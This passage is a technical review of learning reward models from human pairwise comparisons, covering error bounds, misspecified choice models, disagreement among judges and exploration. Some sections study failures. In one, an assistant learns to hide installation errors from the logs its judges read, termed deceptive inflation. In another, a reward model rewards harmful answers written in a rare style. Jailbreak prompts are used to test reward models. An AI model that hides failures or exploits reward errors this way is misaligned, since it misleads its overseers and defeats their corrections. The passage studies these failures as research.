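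The mean in this result is again over the pairs that people compared, so it can be small even when the errors on other pairs are large. Suppose 101 answers are all equally good and people make 10,000 comparisons. They could arrange the answers in a chain and compare each neighbouring pair 100 times, compare every other answer with a single reference answer 100 times, or spread the comparisons evenly over all pairs. The typical error on the compared pairs is 0.2 in all three designs. But the standard error between the two ends of the chain is 2.0, because 100 separate errors accumulate along it. With a reference answer, the standard error between any two other answers is 0.28, and with all pairs compared, it is 0.2 between any two answers.

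Shah and colleagues measure how well the comparisons connect the items using λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian. This matrix records what fraction of the comparisons falls on each pair. λ₂ is zero if the items fall into separate groups with no comparisons between them, and small if the comparisons link the items in a long chain. For d items and n comparisons, their upper bound on the total squared error in the scores is proportional to d/(λ₂n), so poor connections can cancel the benefit of a large dataset.

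Even a well-measured chain of comparisons is useful only because the Bradley–Terry model lets a learner add up the gaps along it. *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons* (2017) examines models without this property. In one of them, the better item wins with the same probability however large its advantage. If people compare every answer only with a reference answer, all the answers better than the reference win equally often, and the learner cannot tell which is best, however many comparisons it collects. A learner that relies on long chains is therefore especially prone to error if people do not choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes.

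### Low reward error with high policy regret

Training favors overrated answers, so a large error on one rarely compared answer can do more damage than small errors on all the others. Suppose A, B and C again have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and people compare A with B thousands of times but C with B only once. C wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, Ford's condition fails, and the estimated reward of C rises to whatever limit the program allows. A policy that picks the answer with the highest estimated reward then always gives C, which is worth 2 less than A. The average loss is 0.54, and further comparisons of A with B do not reduce it.

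Zhu and colleagues prove that this failure is general: for any number of comparisons above one, there is a problem in which the policy that maximises the fitted reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best policy on average. Their remedy is pessimism, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty from each answer's estimated reward before the policy chooses. C would get a very large allowance after a single comparison, so the policy would pick A. If the data cover the best policy's answers well enough, even if they miss some bad answers, the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks in proportion to √((d + ln(1/δ))/n).

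How small would the average error have to be to make pessimism unnecessary? Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call a data distribution safe if every reward model with an average error below ε leads to a policy with regret below L. They measure the error as a share of the range of rewards, and regret on a scale from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. If the distribution gives every action in every state some positive probability, a small enough ε always exists. A sufficient condition is

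$$\varepsilon < \frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt 2}\cdot\frac{\text{range of returns}}{\text{range of rewards}}\cdot D_{\min}\cdot L$$

where γ is the discount factor and D_min is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action in the data.

For a single prompt and a single choice of answer, the discount factor drops out, the two ranges are equal, and the condition becomes ε < D_min·L/√2. With 10,000 equally common answers and a regret limit of 0.1, the average error must be below about 0.000007 of the reward range. The threshold is this strict because the whole error might fall on one answer. It is within a factor of √2 of the best possible threshold.

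In practice, developers would choose ε in advance, and the problem is then a lack of coverage. The researchers prove that a data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and its actions together make up less than a share ε of the data. A reward model can be almost perfect on the rest of the data but assign these actions an enormous reward, which will lead the trained policy to choose them.

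Their example is a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Harmful answers can come in many styles, such as different languages or text with a cat emoji in place of every space. Suppose the emoji style makes up one in 10,000 training examples. If a reward model is wrong by the full range of rewards on that style and right on everything else, its average error is only 0.0001 of that range. Training the chatbot on this reward model could still teach it to answer dangerous requests in the emoji style.

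Collecting examples of that one style would leave another style poorly covered. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies that have no actions in common, the data cannot cover them all well, and no data distribution is safe. With an ε of 0.01, 100 distinct harmful styles would be enough to make every distribution unsafe.

Fluri and colleagues prove a similar result for training with a KL penalty, although the harmful policy must then be rarer in the data. Their reward models can assign arbitrarily large rewards, which overwhelm any fixed penalty. If learned rewards must instead lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty cannot increase any answer's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β). This bound allows Wu and colleagues to guarantee good results without pessimism. The factor is 2.7 if β is 1 but about 22,000 if β is 0.1, so the protection weakens quickly as β decreases.

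These worst-case results show that a harmful reward model could have a low error, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning often does better than its worst case. The results also don't show how much of the misbehaviour seen in practice comes from this mechanism.

### Reward errors that are harmless or helpful

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines how reward errors affect policy-gradient training, which raises an answer's probability in proportion to both its current probability and how far its reward exceeds the policy's current average. An answer whose learned reward is below the average at the start will usually lose probability, so an error in its exact reward is mostly harmless unless it was the best answer.

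Errors on very improbable answers also make little difference when training is limited. Shang and colleagues show that, for a fixed length of training, an error stays harmless if the affected answers are rare enough at the start. The probability they allow shrinks exponentially as training gets longer, so an error that is harmless in a short run can be disastrous in a longer one. This is consistent with the emoji example, because Fluri and colleagues assume that training continues until it finds the best policy for the learned reward.

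Some errors in the reward model can speed up training. In one experiment by Shang and colleagues, the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8, and all the others have −1. If the policy initially gives the best answer 0.1% of the time and the mediocre one 10% of the time, the push towards the mediocre answer is about 90 times as strong as the push towards the best one. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, its average reward approaches 0.8, and progress nearly stops. If the reward model mistakenly scores the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves straight towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues prove that this error can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the best answer starts out rare enough.

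The proof assumes a single prompt, answers that share no features, and updates that take every possible answer into account. In practice, training uses only a limited number of sampled answers. If the best answer is never sampled, marking down the mediocre answer removes the best available option and gains nothing.

A reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how much the policy trained on it will improve. Shang and colleagues trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, treating another reward model's scores as the true reward. They compared ordinary ranking accuracy with a version that doesn't count mistakes about answers scoring below the policy's average. The adjusted version usually predicted the improvement in true reward better, but its correlation with that improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. More comparisons may well improve a reward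 model's accuracy without improving the policy by a similar amount.

### Fitting scores or differences

People or programs can score each answer separately instead of comparing answers. Shah and colleagues found that the error falls at the same rate for scores and comparisons, apart from constant factors, so the better choice depends on how noisy each kind of judgement is. Developers who already have scores can fit a model either to the scores themselves or to the differences in score between answers to the same prompt.

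*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, September 2026) compares these two options. Suppose a grader is stricter on some prompts and gives every answer to them two points less. If a model fitted to the scores can't account for this shift, its other estimates will be distorted. The shift has no effect on which policy is best, and taking the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt removes it.

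But differences can also discard useful information. If nearly all the answers to each prompt are alike in the feature that determines their quality, their differences provide little information, while scores can still be compared between prompts. Lee and colleagues prove that for linear rewards neither method is always better, and they confirm this in simulations with 200 prompts and eight answers to each. Without shifts between prompts, fitting the scores gave lower regret in every run where the same prompt could have both good and bad answers. When prompts rarely had both, fitting differences became better once the shifts were large enough.

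They also tested both methods on language-model answers to 1,000 prompts, using 800 for training and 200 for testing. Three existing reward models supplied the scores. With 64 or more scored answers per prompt, fitting differences gave significantly lower regret for all three. With 512, regret was 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0% lower. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked at most nine answers per prompt, so the experiment is most relevant where programs can score many answers per prompt.

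The pairwise method in this study minimises squared errors in numeric differences, and Lee and colleagues leave open whether the same trade-off holds for the logistic loss that developers use with human choices. Their bounds for a finite list of rewards treat the number of prompts and the number of answers per prompt separately. More answers reduce the noise within each prompt, but part of the error shrinks only with more prompts. In their setting, a learner can therefore learn less about new prompts from 10,000 scored answers spread over 100 prompts than from the same number spread over 5,000.

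## What is learned when people do not choose as the model assumes

The accuracy guarantees in the previous section assume that people choose as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. If they don't, the learned reward usually still converges as data accumulate, but it can be to the wrong reward. Robert Berk proved in 1966 that a Bayesian learner whose candidate models are all false eventually puts nearly all its probability on the ones closest to the truth. Halbert White published the matching result for maximum likelihood in 1982. In both results, distance from the truth is the KL divergence, here between choice probabilities instead of policies.

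Suppose people prefer answer i to answer j with probability p_ij, and this pair makes up a share w_ij of the data. Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimising the logistic loss on unlimited data is the same as minimising

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{ij}\,\|\,\sigma(r_i-r_j)\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The minimum is zero if some reward reproduces every choice probability. Otherwise the learner settles on the compromise with the smallest weighted error.

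### Growing confidence in a wrong ranking

Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, the other 40% rank them B, C, A, and the learner cannot tell the two groups apart. Each judge always follows their own ranking. If judges compare the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting rewards are 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C.

| Comparison | How often the first answer wins | What the learned reward predicts |
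|---|---|---|
| A with B | 60% | 42% |
| A with C | 60% | 78% |
| B with C | 100% | 82% |

The learned reward ranks B first, although most judges prefer A to B, and more data increase the learner's confidence in this ranking. Among rewards that do not put B above A, the best fit is a tie, with A and B both at 1.39. Each comparison multiplies the odds against that tie by about 1.005 on average, so the odds are typically about 160 to 1 after 1,000 comparisons and about 10²² to 1 after 10,000. When an interface fault reversed ten early labels, correct labels eventually outweighed them. Here, collecting more data does not help, because every new batch contains the same mismatch between how people choose and how the model assumes they choose.

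The result also depends on which pairs people compare. If judges never compared B with C, the fit would match the other two percentages exactly and rank A first. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a general version of this for choices that are close to 50–50. If a reward explains the choices, the log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must sum to zero. The fit discards any part of the log odds that breaks this rule, and the weights w_ij determine what remains. A learner that selects its own questions changes these weights, and so can change the reward it learns.

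A wrong reward can also fit the data perfectly. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry model fits exactly whenever the winning and losing answers come independently from two sources. A developer might create such data by taking every winner from a strong language model and every loser from a weak one. An answer's learned reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between its frequency in the strong model's output and its frequency in the weak model's. An answer that makes up 4% of the strong model's output and 1% of the weak model's gets a reward of ln 4, or about 1.39, whatever people think of it. Checking accuracy on held-out comparisons would not reveal the problem.

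### Judging decisions instead of rewards

When people compare fragments of behaviour, the usual assumption is that they add up the rewards inside each fragment. This sum is the partial return. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposes that people instead judge how far a fragment departs from the best course of action. The researchers call this departure regret, which here describes a fragment and not a trained policy. Without discounting or chance, it is

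$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big(\text{rewards collected} + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big)$$

where V*(s) is the highest return available from state s onwards. If chance affects the result, the regret of each step is the expected return of the best action minus that of the action taken, so luck does not count.

Suppose a delivery van receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its destination. In one clip it drives two steps towards the destination, and in another it drives two steps away. Both clips have a return of −2, so the partial-return model predicts that judges will split evenly. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second has a regret of 4, because the van wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that judges will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

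If people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons provably identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one. Optimal fragments have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the learner can tell from the comparisons which fragments are optimal and hence which actions are best. This holds with or without noise, even if the learner does not know the discount factor. Under the partial-return model, comparisons of single steps contain no information about the discount factor.

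An error-free judge who chose by regret could also reveal whether a gamble is worth taking, which a judge who looks only at rewards cannot do. Suppose a safe option gives a reward of 0, and a gamble either loses 10 or wins w, with equal probability. When w is 11, the judge who looks at regret prefers both results of the gamble to the safe option, even the loss, because gambling was the right decision. When w is 9, the same judge prefers the safe option to both. But these choices are informative only if the judge already knows whether to gamble.

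To find out how people actually choose, the researchers recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The task involved a van moving on a 10 × 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50, hitting a sheep lost 50, and each step usually lost a small amount. The workers first learned these rules, with rewards described as dollars, and drove the van themselves. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips of the van. After removing workers who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

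On held-out preferences, the average logistic loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model gave the observed choices a geometric average probability of 57%, and the partial-return model 54%. Regret describes the choices better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The researchers had taught the workers the rewards and the map, which favoured the regret model. They also collected part of the data solely to help the partial-return model, and without those data its policies did worse than acting at random.

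With about 18 to 91 preferences, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often than the other model. With about 181 or more, both models always did, although the regret model's policies usually earned slightly more reward.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, explain why the wrong model of human choice can work so well. If people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by partial return, the learner fits each action's optimal advantage, which is the action's regret with its sign reversed. The best action in every state then scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a policy that maximises the total score picks the best actions, as it would under the true reward. Learning also tends to be faster, because each score shows immediately whether an action was a mistake.

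Estimation errors weaken this result. If the learned scores around some loop add up to more than zero, a policy can circle forever and never finish its task. If every loop has a negative total, the policy will always try to finish, even when it should not. Knox and colleagues compared maximising the total score with taking the highest-scoring action at each step. The two methods performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 simulated runs, and the best loop's total predicted which method would do better in 73 of those 75. Adding clips that continue after the task has ended reduces the bias but does not remove it.

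An advantage also depends on the environment in which people judged it. In the workshop example, the direct route earned 5 and the detour through W earned 5.6, so the advantage is −0.6 for the direct route and 0 for the detour. If the road beyond W closes and the task now ends there, the detour earns only 2. Its learned advantage is still higher, so the robot takes it and earns 3 less than it would have on the direct route. Language models that treat each answer as a separate decision avoid the loop problem, because they only need to pick the highest-scoring answer to the current prompt.

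### Mistaken beliefs about what follows

A judge who considers the future may be wrong about it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) describes a judge who wants a robot to reach treasure on the right of a grid. The left edge is a dead end, but the judge believes that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, and so prefers a clip in which the robot goes left. A learner that uses the real map, and assumes the judge does too, will infer a large reward at the left edge.

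They solve this by modeling each fragment's score as a bootstrapped return, which is the sum of the rewards collected and V(s_end), the value that the judge assigns to the final state. The learner fits the reward and V together without requiring V to be accurate, so V can represent the mistaken belief while the reward remains correct. In chess, for example, V could account for a judge's preference for positions in which the opponent has lost a queen, while the reward still depends only on winning.

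Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works if some reward describes the judge's preferences over complete futures and the judge prefers one fragment to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The imagined futures must also settle into the same long-run pattern wherever they start. Under these conditions, if a reward and V together explain all the judge's choices, that reward ranks complete futures correctly.

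On a 5 × 5 grid, the method recovered the same reward from two simulated judges who had the same goal, although only one of them believed that the robot could pass through walls. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to bring the root-mean-square error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for 25 squares. Learning was even slower when the judge's values for final states were larger. Showing pairs of clips that end in the same square speeds up learning, because the judge's value for that square then cancels out.

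The table gives Marklund and Van Roy's conclusions on whether unlimited comparisons yield an aligned reward for each combination of how people choose and how the learner assumes they choose. A fragment's cumulative advantage is the negative of its regret.

| How people choose | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
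| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage | Only if people's beliefs are correct | Only if people's beliefs are correct | Only if people's beliefs are correct |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest of the three assumptions because partial return is a special case of it, with V equal to zero everywhere. But it does not help when judges choose by advantage and have false beliefs.

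### Seeing only part of what happened

Even judges who understand the environment can be wrong about what a system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages from the log that judges read. Suppose a successful installation is worth 2, a visible failure is worth 0, and a hidden failure is worth −1 because it is harder to repair. Successes and hidden failures produce the same clean log. If judges believe that 80% of clean logs mean success, they value a clean log at 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. They therefore prefer a hidden failure to a visible one 80% of the time, and even with unlimited comparisons, the learner assigns hidden failures a value of 1.4 instead of −1.

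The researchers assume that judges choose by expected return, given their beliefs about what they cannot see. They prove that if the same course of events always produces the same observations for judges, standard RLHF favours the policy that looks best to them. If that policy is not truly optimal, it must show at least one of two faults. Deceptive inflation is making results look better than they are, for example by hiding errors. Overjustification is sacrificing some true return to make a good impression, for example by cluttering the log with reassuring detail.

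The discrepancy would disappear if judges knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it. In the example, judges who knew that the assistant had learned to hide errors would be less confident that a clean log means success. Beliefs that were accurate early in training can therefore cause errors as the policy changes.

A learner that knows what judges believe can sometimes infer the true returns from their feedback. But it cannot tell from the clean log alone whether success and hidden failure are worth 2 and −1 or 1 and 3, since both pairs average 1.4 under the judges' beliefs. The researchers prove that feedback of this kind determines returns up to a constant and a set of such indistinguishable changes. This set is empty in some settings but large enough in others to allow arbitrarily high policy regret. Their small experiments show that modelling the judges' limited view can improve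 the policy, but a developer would first have to find out what the judges believe.

The learner's own view may be limited as well. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that has to infer hidden states, such as a user's intentions, using an imperfect model of how those states change. They assume that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for the correctly inferred states. With N comparisons, d features and an average error of ε in the learner's beliefs about the hidden states, the bound on the reward error has roughly the form

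$$C_1\sqrt{\frac{d}{N}} + C_2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the problem, and the formula omits logarithmic factors. Extra comparisons shrink only the first term. To halve the second, the learner must cut the error in its beliefs to a quarter, which calls for a better model of the hidden states. This is an upper limit on the error, so it does not prove that the second part of the error always remains.

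### Differences among judges that the learner cannot see

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a judge's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the judge's identity, mood or instructions. They prove that if people compare all pairs equally often and the model can give each answer any score, the learned reward ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the others.

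Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the minimum of the loss, the upward and downward pushes on each answer's score must balance, so the answer's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big]$$

The right-hand side rises whenever r(y) rises, so the answer with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward. In the example with two types of judge, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average, B wins 70% and C wins 20%, which is why B comes first.

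This ranking can be the reverse of the ranking by average utility. Suppose the 60% of judges who rank A first value A, B and C at 4, 1 and 0, while the other 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1. The averages are 2.4, 1.4 and 0.4, so a policy trained to give B instead of A loses 1.0 in average utility. The learned reward ranks B above A even though the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

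The learner can also go wrong by following the majority. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If the information has a value of 10 for the 20% of users who need it and −1 for the others, whose time it wastes, including it has an average value of 1.2. But users prefer the response that includes it in only 20% of comparisons, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

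No method of fitting the same data can always recover average utility, because populations with different average utilities can make identical choices. Suppose 70% of judges favour A by 1 and 30% favour B by 3, and all choose noisily according to the Bradley–Terry model. A wins 52.6% of comparisons, although B is better by 0.2 on average. A would win just as often if every judge favoured it by about 0.10. Halpern and colleagues attribute this ambiguity to the logistic curve, which compresses strong preferences more than weak ones.

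A Borda count also has the weaknesses of a voting rule. In the three-answer example, the judges who prefer A could make it win by falsely reporting that they prefer C to B. A would also win if the dataset contained four wordings of it instead of one and judges were indifferent between them, even though no one had changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but someone must decide what counts as close.

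Sharing parameters across answers can cause a further failure. Halpern and colleagues review a proof that a reward made of weighted features can rank one answer above a second even when every judge prefers the second. This can happen because the weights have to fit all the comparisons at once, and a unanimous preference may depend on a feature difference that matters little elsewhere. The true reward may then lie outside the set the learner considers, a problem that can get worse when an agent acts on what it has learned.

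Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches average utility despite disagreement if hidden context adds independent noise with the same well-behaved distribution to every answer. Ordinary inconsistency may come close to meeting this condition. The Pell Grant example does not meet it, because the disagreement comes from a lasting difference between groups of users and affects some answers more than others.

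### Learning from disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which estimates a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. They tested it on a public dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one. The reward model had no information about which instruction applied to each comparison. In one version of the method, the answers themselves explained 89% of the variation in reward for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. This drop revealed the conflict between the two instructions.

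They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are requests designed to get past a chatbot's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer in 25.1% of pairs. Judging each answer by the bottom 1% of its estimated range of scores reduced this to 20.3% in one version of the method and 13.4% in another, but accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to about 66%. Without this adjustment, the two versions preferred the harmful answer more often than the ordinary model did, in 30.5% and 32.1% of pairs. They tested only the reward models and did not use them to train a chatbot.

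Other methods, such as Nash learning from human feedback, avoid reducing preferences to a single score. Nash learning looks for a policy whose answers people prefer to those of any other policy at least half the time. In the three-answer example it would choose A, which beats both alternatives 60% of the time. Taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward would also favour A. Neither method would help low-income students in the Pell Grant example, because both ignore how strongly people feel.

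Halpern and colleagues report worst-case results for judges whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and whose choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with sharpness η, where a larger η means more consistent choices. If each judge makes one comparison and η is large, then for any method there are cases where the best possible average utility is about η/2 times what the method achieves. Nash learning does no worse than this, but for choosing the answer with the highest Borda count, the worst-case ratio is at least about η.

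If each judge compares answers A and B once and each answer wins half the time, all the judges may be indifferent, or half may strongly prefer A and half B. Asking each judge to compare the pair twice can distinguish these cases, because indifferent judges contradict themselves about half the time, while those with strong views almost always repeat their choice. Halpern and colleagues describe proofs that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per judge are enough to identify the mix of preference types in the population. A developer could then choose explicitly between maximising average utility and protecting a minority.

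## When later data correct early errors, in theory

If a learner keeps every comparison and people continue to compare the same answers, later data correct an early error. The likelihood of a dataset is a product with one factor for each comparison, so the order of the comparisons doesn't affect it. A hundred mistaken labels have the same effect on the best-fitting reward whether they come first, last or scattered among the others.

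Suppose answer A is better than B by 1, but the first 100 labels all favour B. Of the n labels that follow, 73.1% favour A on average, so the estimated gap is typically about

$$\ln\frac{0.731\,n}{0.269\,n+100}$$

After 100 later comparisons, the estimate is still −0.55. It reaches zero after about 216, after which the ranking is correct on average, and comes within 0.1 of the true gap after about 3,500. If the true gap were only 0.1, the ranking would take about 2,000 comparisons to recover, because later labels would favour A only slightly more often than B.

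The bias from the 100 bad labels shrinks faster than sampling error. For large n, the bias is about 372/n and the standard error is about 2.26/√n, so the bias falls below the standard error after roughly 27,000 comparisons.

This dilution works only if the bad labels' share of the data keeps shrinking. If a developer filled 10% of every training batch from the faulty early set, the estimated gap would settle at 0.65 instead of 1, however long training continued. The argument also assumes that training finds the reward that fits the data best, which a neural network trained in stages may not do.

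### When the estimate decides what people compare

The order of comparisons starts to matter when the current estimate determines which ones come next. The likelihood is still a product, but an early error can prevent people from making the comparisons that would correct it.

Suppose a learner repeatedly compares an option with a rival and drops the option for good once its losses exceed its wins by m. The option is better than its rival and wins 60% of comparisons. Let h be the probability that the option ever falls one loss behind. It loses the first comparison with probability 0.4. Otherwise it is one win ahead and must fall two steps to be one loss behind, which has probability h². So h = 0.4 + 0.6h², and the solution that applies here is h = 2/3. To fall m losses behind, the option must fall one step m times, so the learner drops it with probability (2/3)^m.

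| Margin m | Chance of dropping the better option for ever | Average comparisons before the learner drops an option that wins only 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 5 |
| 5 | 13% | 25 |
| 10 | 1.7% | 50 |
| 20 | 0.03% | 100 |

Lock-in can happen by chance in this example, even though no label is faulty. Widening the margin m reduces this risk exponentially, while the testing needed to drop a bad option grows only in proportion to m. Faulty labels use up part of the margin. If the first ten labels wrongly go against the better option, the learner is certain to drop it when m is 10 and has a 1.7% chance of dropping it when m is 20. A learner that never dropped any option would need about 50 non-faulty labels to offset those ten.

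### Incomplete learning in economics

Economists studied this problem decades earlier, in the case of a seller who has to learn what price to charge. In 1974 Michael Rothschild asked whether a seller who maximises long-run discounted revenue would eventually find the best price. The answer is in general no, as *Dynamic Pricing under Finite Space Demand Uncertainty* (Tehrani, Zhai and Zhao, 2012) recounts. Under the plan that earns the most on average, the seller tries other prices a limited number of times and then settles on one, which may be wrong. Andrew McLennan showed in 1984 that this incomplete learning can occur even when the seller can charge any price in a range and only two demand curves are possible.

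Suppose the chance of a sale at price p is either 1.25 − 0.15p or 0.75 − 0.05p, for prices between $3 and $8. The best price is $4.17 under the first curve and $7.50 under the second. The curves cross at $5, where the chance of a sale is 50% under both. A seller who thinks the curves equally likely, and who maximises expected revenue from the next customer, charges exactly $5. Sales at that price give no information about which curve is true, so the seller's belief never changes. Expected revenue stays at $2.50 per customer, although the best price would earn $2.60 under the first curve or $2.81 under the second. A seller who starts near even odds can also drift towards $5, because the price becomes less informative as the odds become more even.

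J. Michael Harrison, Bora Keskin and Assaf Zeevi analysed short-sighted sellers of this kind and found that avoiding any price at which the two curves' predictions are too close solves the problem. The seller's belief then converges to the truth exponentially fast, and the total revenue lost stays finite. If the predictions must differ by at least 5 percentage points, the seller in the example has to stay at least 50 cents away from $5, which lowers expected revenue at even odds by only 1%.

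Tehrani and colleagues propose a rule that needs no deliberate experiments, in which the seller always charges the best price for whichever curve has predicted past sales better. The total loss again stays finite, provided the two curves predict different sales at each curve's best price, because every sale is then evidence about both curves. A reward model has similar protection when answers share features, since comparing B with C can then provide information about A.

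### Waiting for the best answer to turn up

In reward learning, people often compare answers that the policy itself produces. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, use the term "passive exploration" for the case where these answers vary only because of the policy's own randomness. They prove that passive exploration can be extremely slow.

Their example has one prompt and two answers. A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0.5, and the starting policy gives A with a tiny probability ε. In each round, an online version of direct preference optimisation draws two answers from the current policy, records which one the judge prefers, and refits the policy to all the data. At first, both draws are almost always B. Every candidate policy fits a comparison of B with itself equally well, so the learner can keep the starting policy, in which case the next two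 draws are almost certainly B again. A typically takes about 1/(2ε) rounds to appear.

The proof sets ε to e^(−1/(8β)), which shrinks as the KL penalty gets weaker. With this ε, there is a roughly 37% chance that every policy in the first ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the best policy under the penalty. That is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02, 134,000 for β = 0.01 and 36 billion for β = 0.005.

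Strictly speaking, this is a delay rather than lock-in, because the policy keeps its small chance of producing A. The error becomes permanent if training stops before later data correct it, and may become permanent if training makes A even rarer.

In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, Li, Oh and Li (2025) simulated a policy that chose among 1,000 options and at first rarely sampled the best one. They trained it with direct preference optimisation for 5,000 iterations, using 32 pairs of sampled options in each. After 160,000 comparisons, the policy had never sampled the best option and put nearly all its probability on an inferior one. With each of three versions of an exploration bonus, the policy found the best option. The researchers designed the example to make passive exploration fail, so it does not show how often this happens in practice.

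### When a KL penalty is enough

Wu and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that greedy sampling with a KL penalty is enough to correct early errors. Greedy sampling always uses the best policy for the current reward estimate. In each round, one answer comes from the current policy and the other from the starting policy, and the learner refits the reward to all the data. The proof makes the same assumptions as their bound on reward error, including that rewards lie between 0 and 1.

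The proof relies on the penalty limiting how far any answer's probability can fall, as well as how far it can rise. The best policy under the penalty gives every answer at least e^(−1/β) times its starting probability. With β at 1, an answer that starts at 10% stays above 3.6%, however badly it did in early comparisons. The learner therefore cannot drop the answer and keeps receiving comparisons that could correct the estimate.

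Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, prove a sharper version. Under the penalty, any two reward estimates lead to policies whose probabilities for an answer differ by a factor of at most e^(2/β). If a reward error affects the current policy's answers, earlier policies must also have produced those answers reasonably often, so past comparisons contain evidence of the error. After t rounds, the fit to past comparisons limits the average squared error on them to roughly 1/t, and the average under the current policy to roughly e^(2/β)/t. The loss in each round is at most 1/β times an average of this kind. Adding up 1/t over T rounds gives about ln T, so with N candidate rewards and an accepted failure probability of δ,

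$$\text{total regret after } T \text{ rounds} \;\le\; C\,\frac{1}{\beta}\,e^{2/\beta}\,\ln T\,\ln\frac{NT}{\delta}$$

where C is a constant. The total grows so slowly that the average loss per round approaches zero.

This guarantee is compatible with the failure that Xie and colleagues describe, because the factor e^(2/β) is very large when the penalty is weak. Regret is also measured against the best policy *under the penalty*, which may itself be far from the best possible policy. Suppose the rewards are again 1 and 0.5, and the starting policy gives A once in a million answers. With β at 1, the best policy under the penalty gives A less than twice in a million answers, so a learner that never discovers A loses less than a millionth of a unit. By the theorem's measure this is success, although the system almost never gives its best answer. With β at 0.01, the best policy under the penalty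 gives A nearly every time, and a learner that never discovers A loses about 0.36. The greedy learner then takes around 500,000 rounds to reach its first comparison of A with B.

Good coverage can make up for a weak penalty. If the starting policy gives A 10% of the time, the answers drawn from that policy keep including A even when the current policy has almost stopped giving it. An early run of losses delays the learner but cannot remove A from the data. This protection depends on continuing to draw one answer from the starting policy. Xie and colleagues warn that if both answers come from the current policy, learning can fail under a weak penalty even when the starting policy has good coverage.

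Wu and colleagues leave open whether their bound needs a factor that grows exponentially with 1/β. The two-answer example satisfies their assumptions and shows that some exponential growth is unavoidable for greedy sampling if the learner keeps the starting policy whenever candidates fit equally well. It remains unclear how fast the factor must grow, since the exponent is 1/(8β) in the example and 2/β in the bound of Wang and colleagues.

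Wang and colleagues also compare greedy sampling with methods that add a bonus for uncertain answers. The bonus removes the exponential factor, but the guarantee then depends on the eluder dimension, which measures how often a learner that fits all earlier comparisons can still mispredict a new one. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, this dimension is roughly the number of features. Ignoring constants, greedy sampling has the better guarantee when e^(2/β) ln T is below the eluder dimension. With 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons, this holds when β is above about 0.34.

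Their simulation with three prompts, three answers and five candidate rewards showed the same pattern. Greedy sampling lost less when the penalty was strong or moderate, and the bonus did better once the penalty was weak enough. The learner observed rewards directly, so the simulation does not show how weak the penalty would have to be for the bonus to do better if the learner saw comparisons instead.

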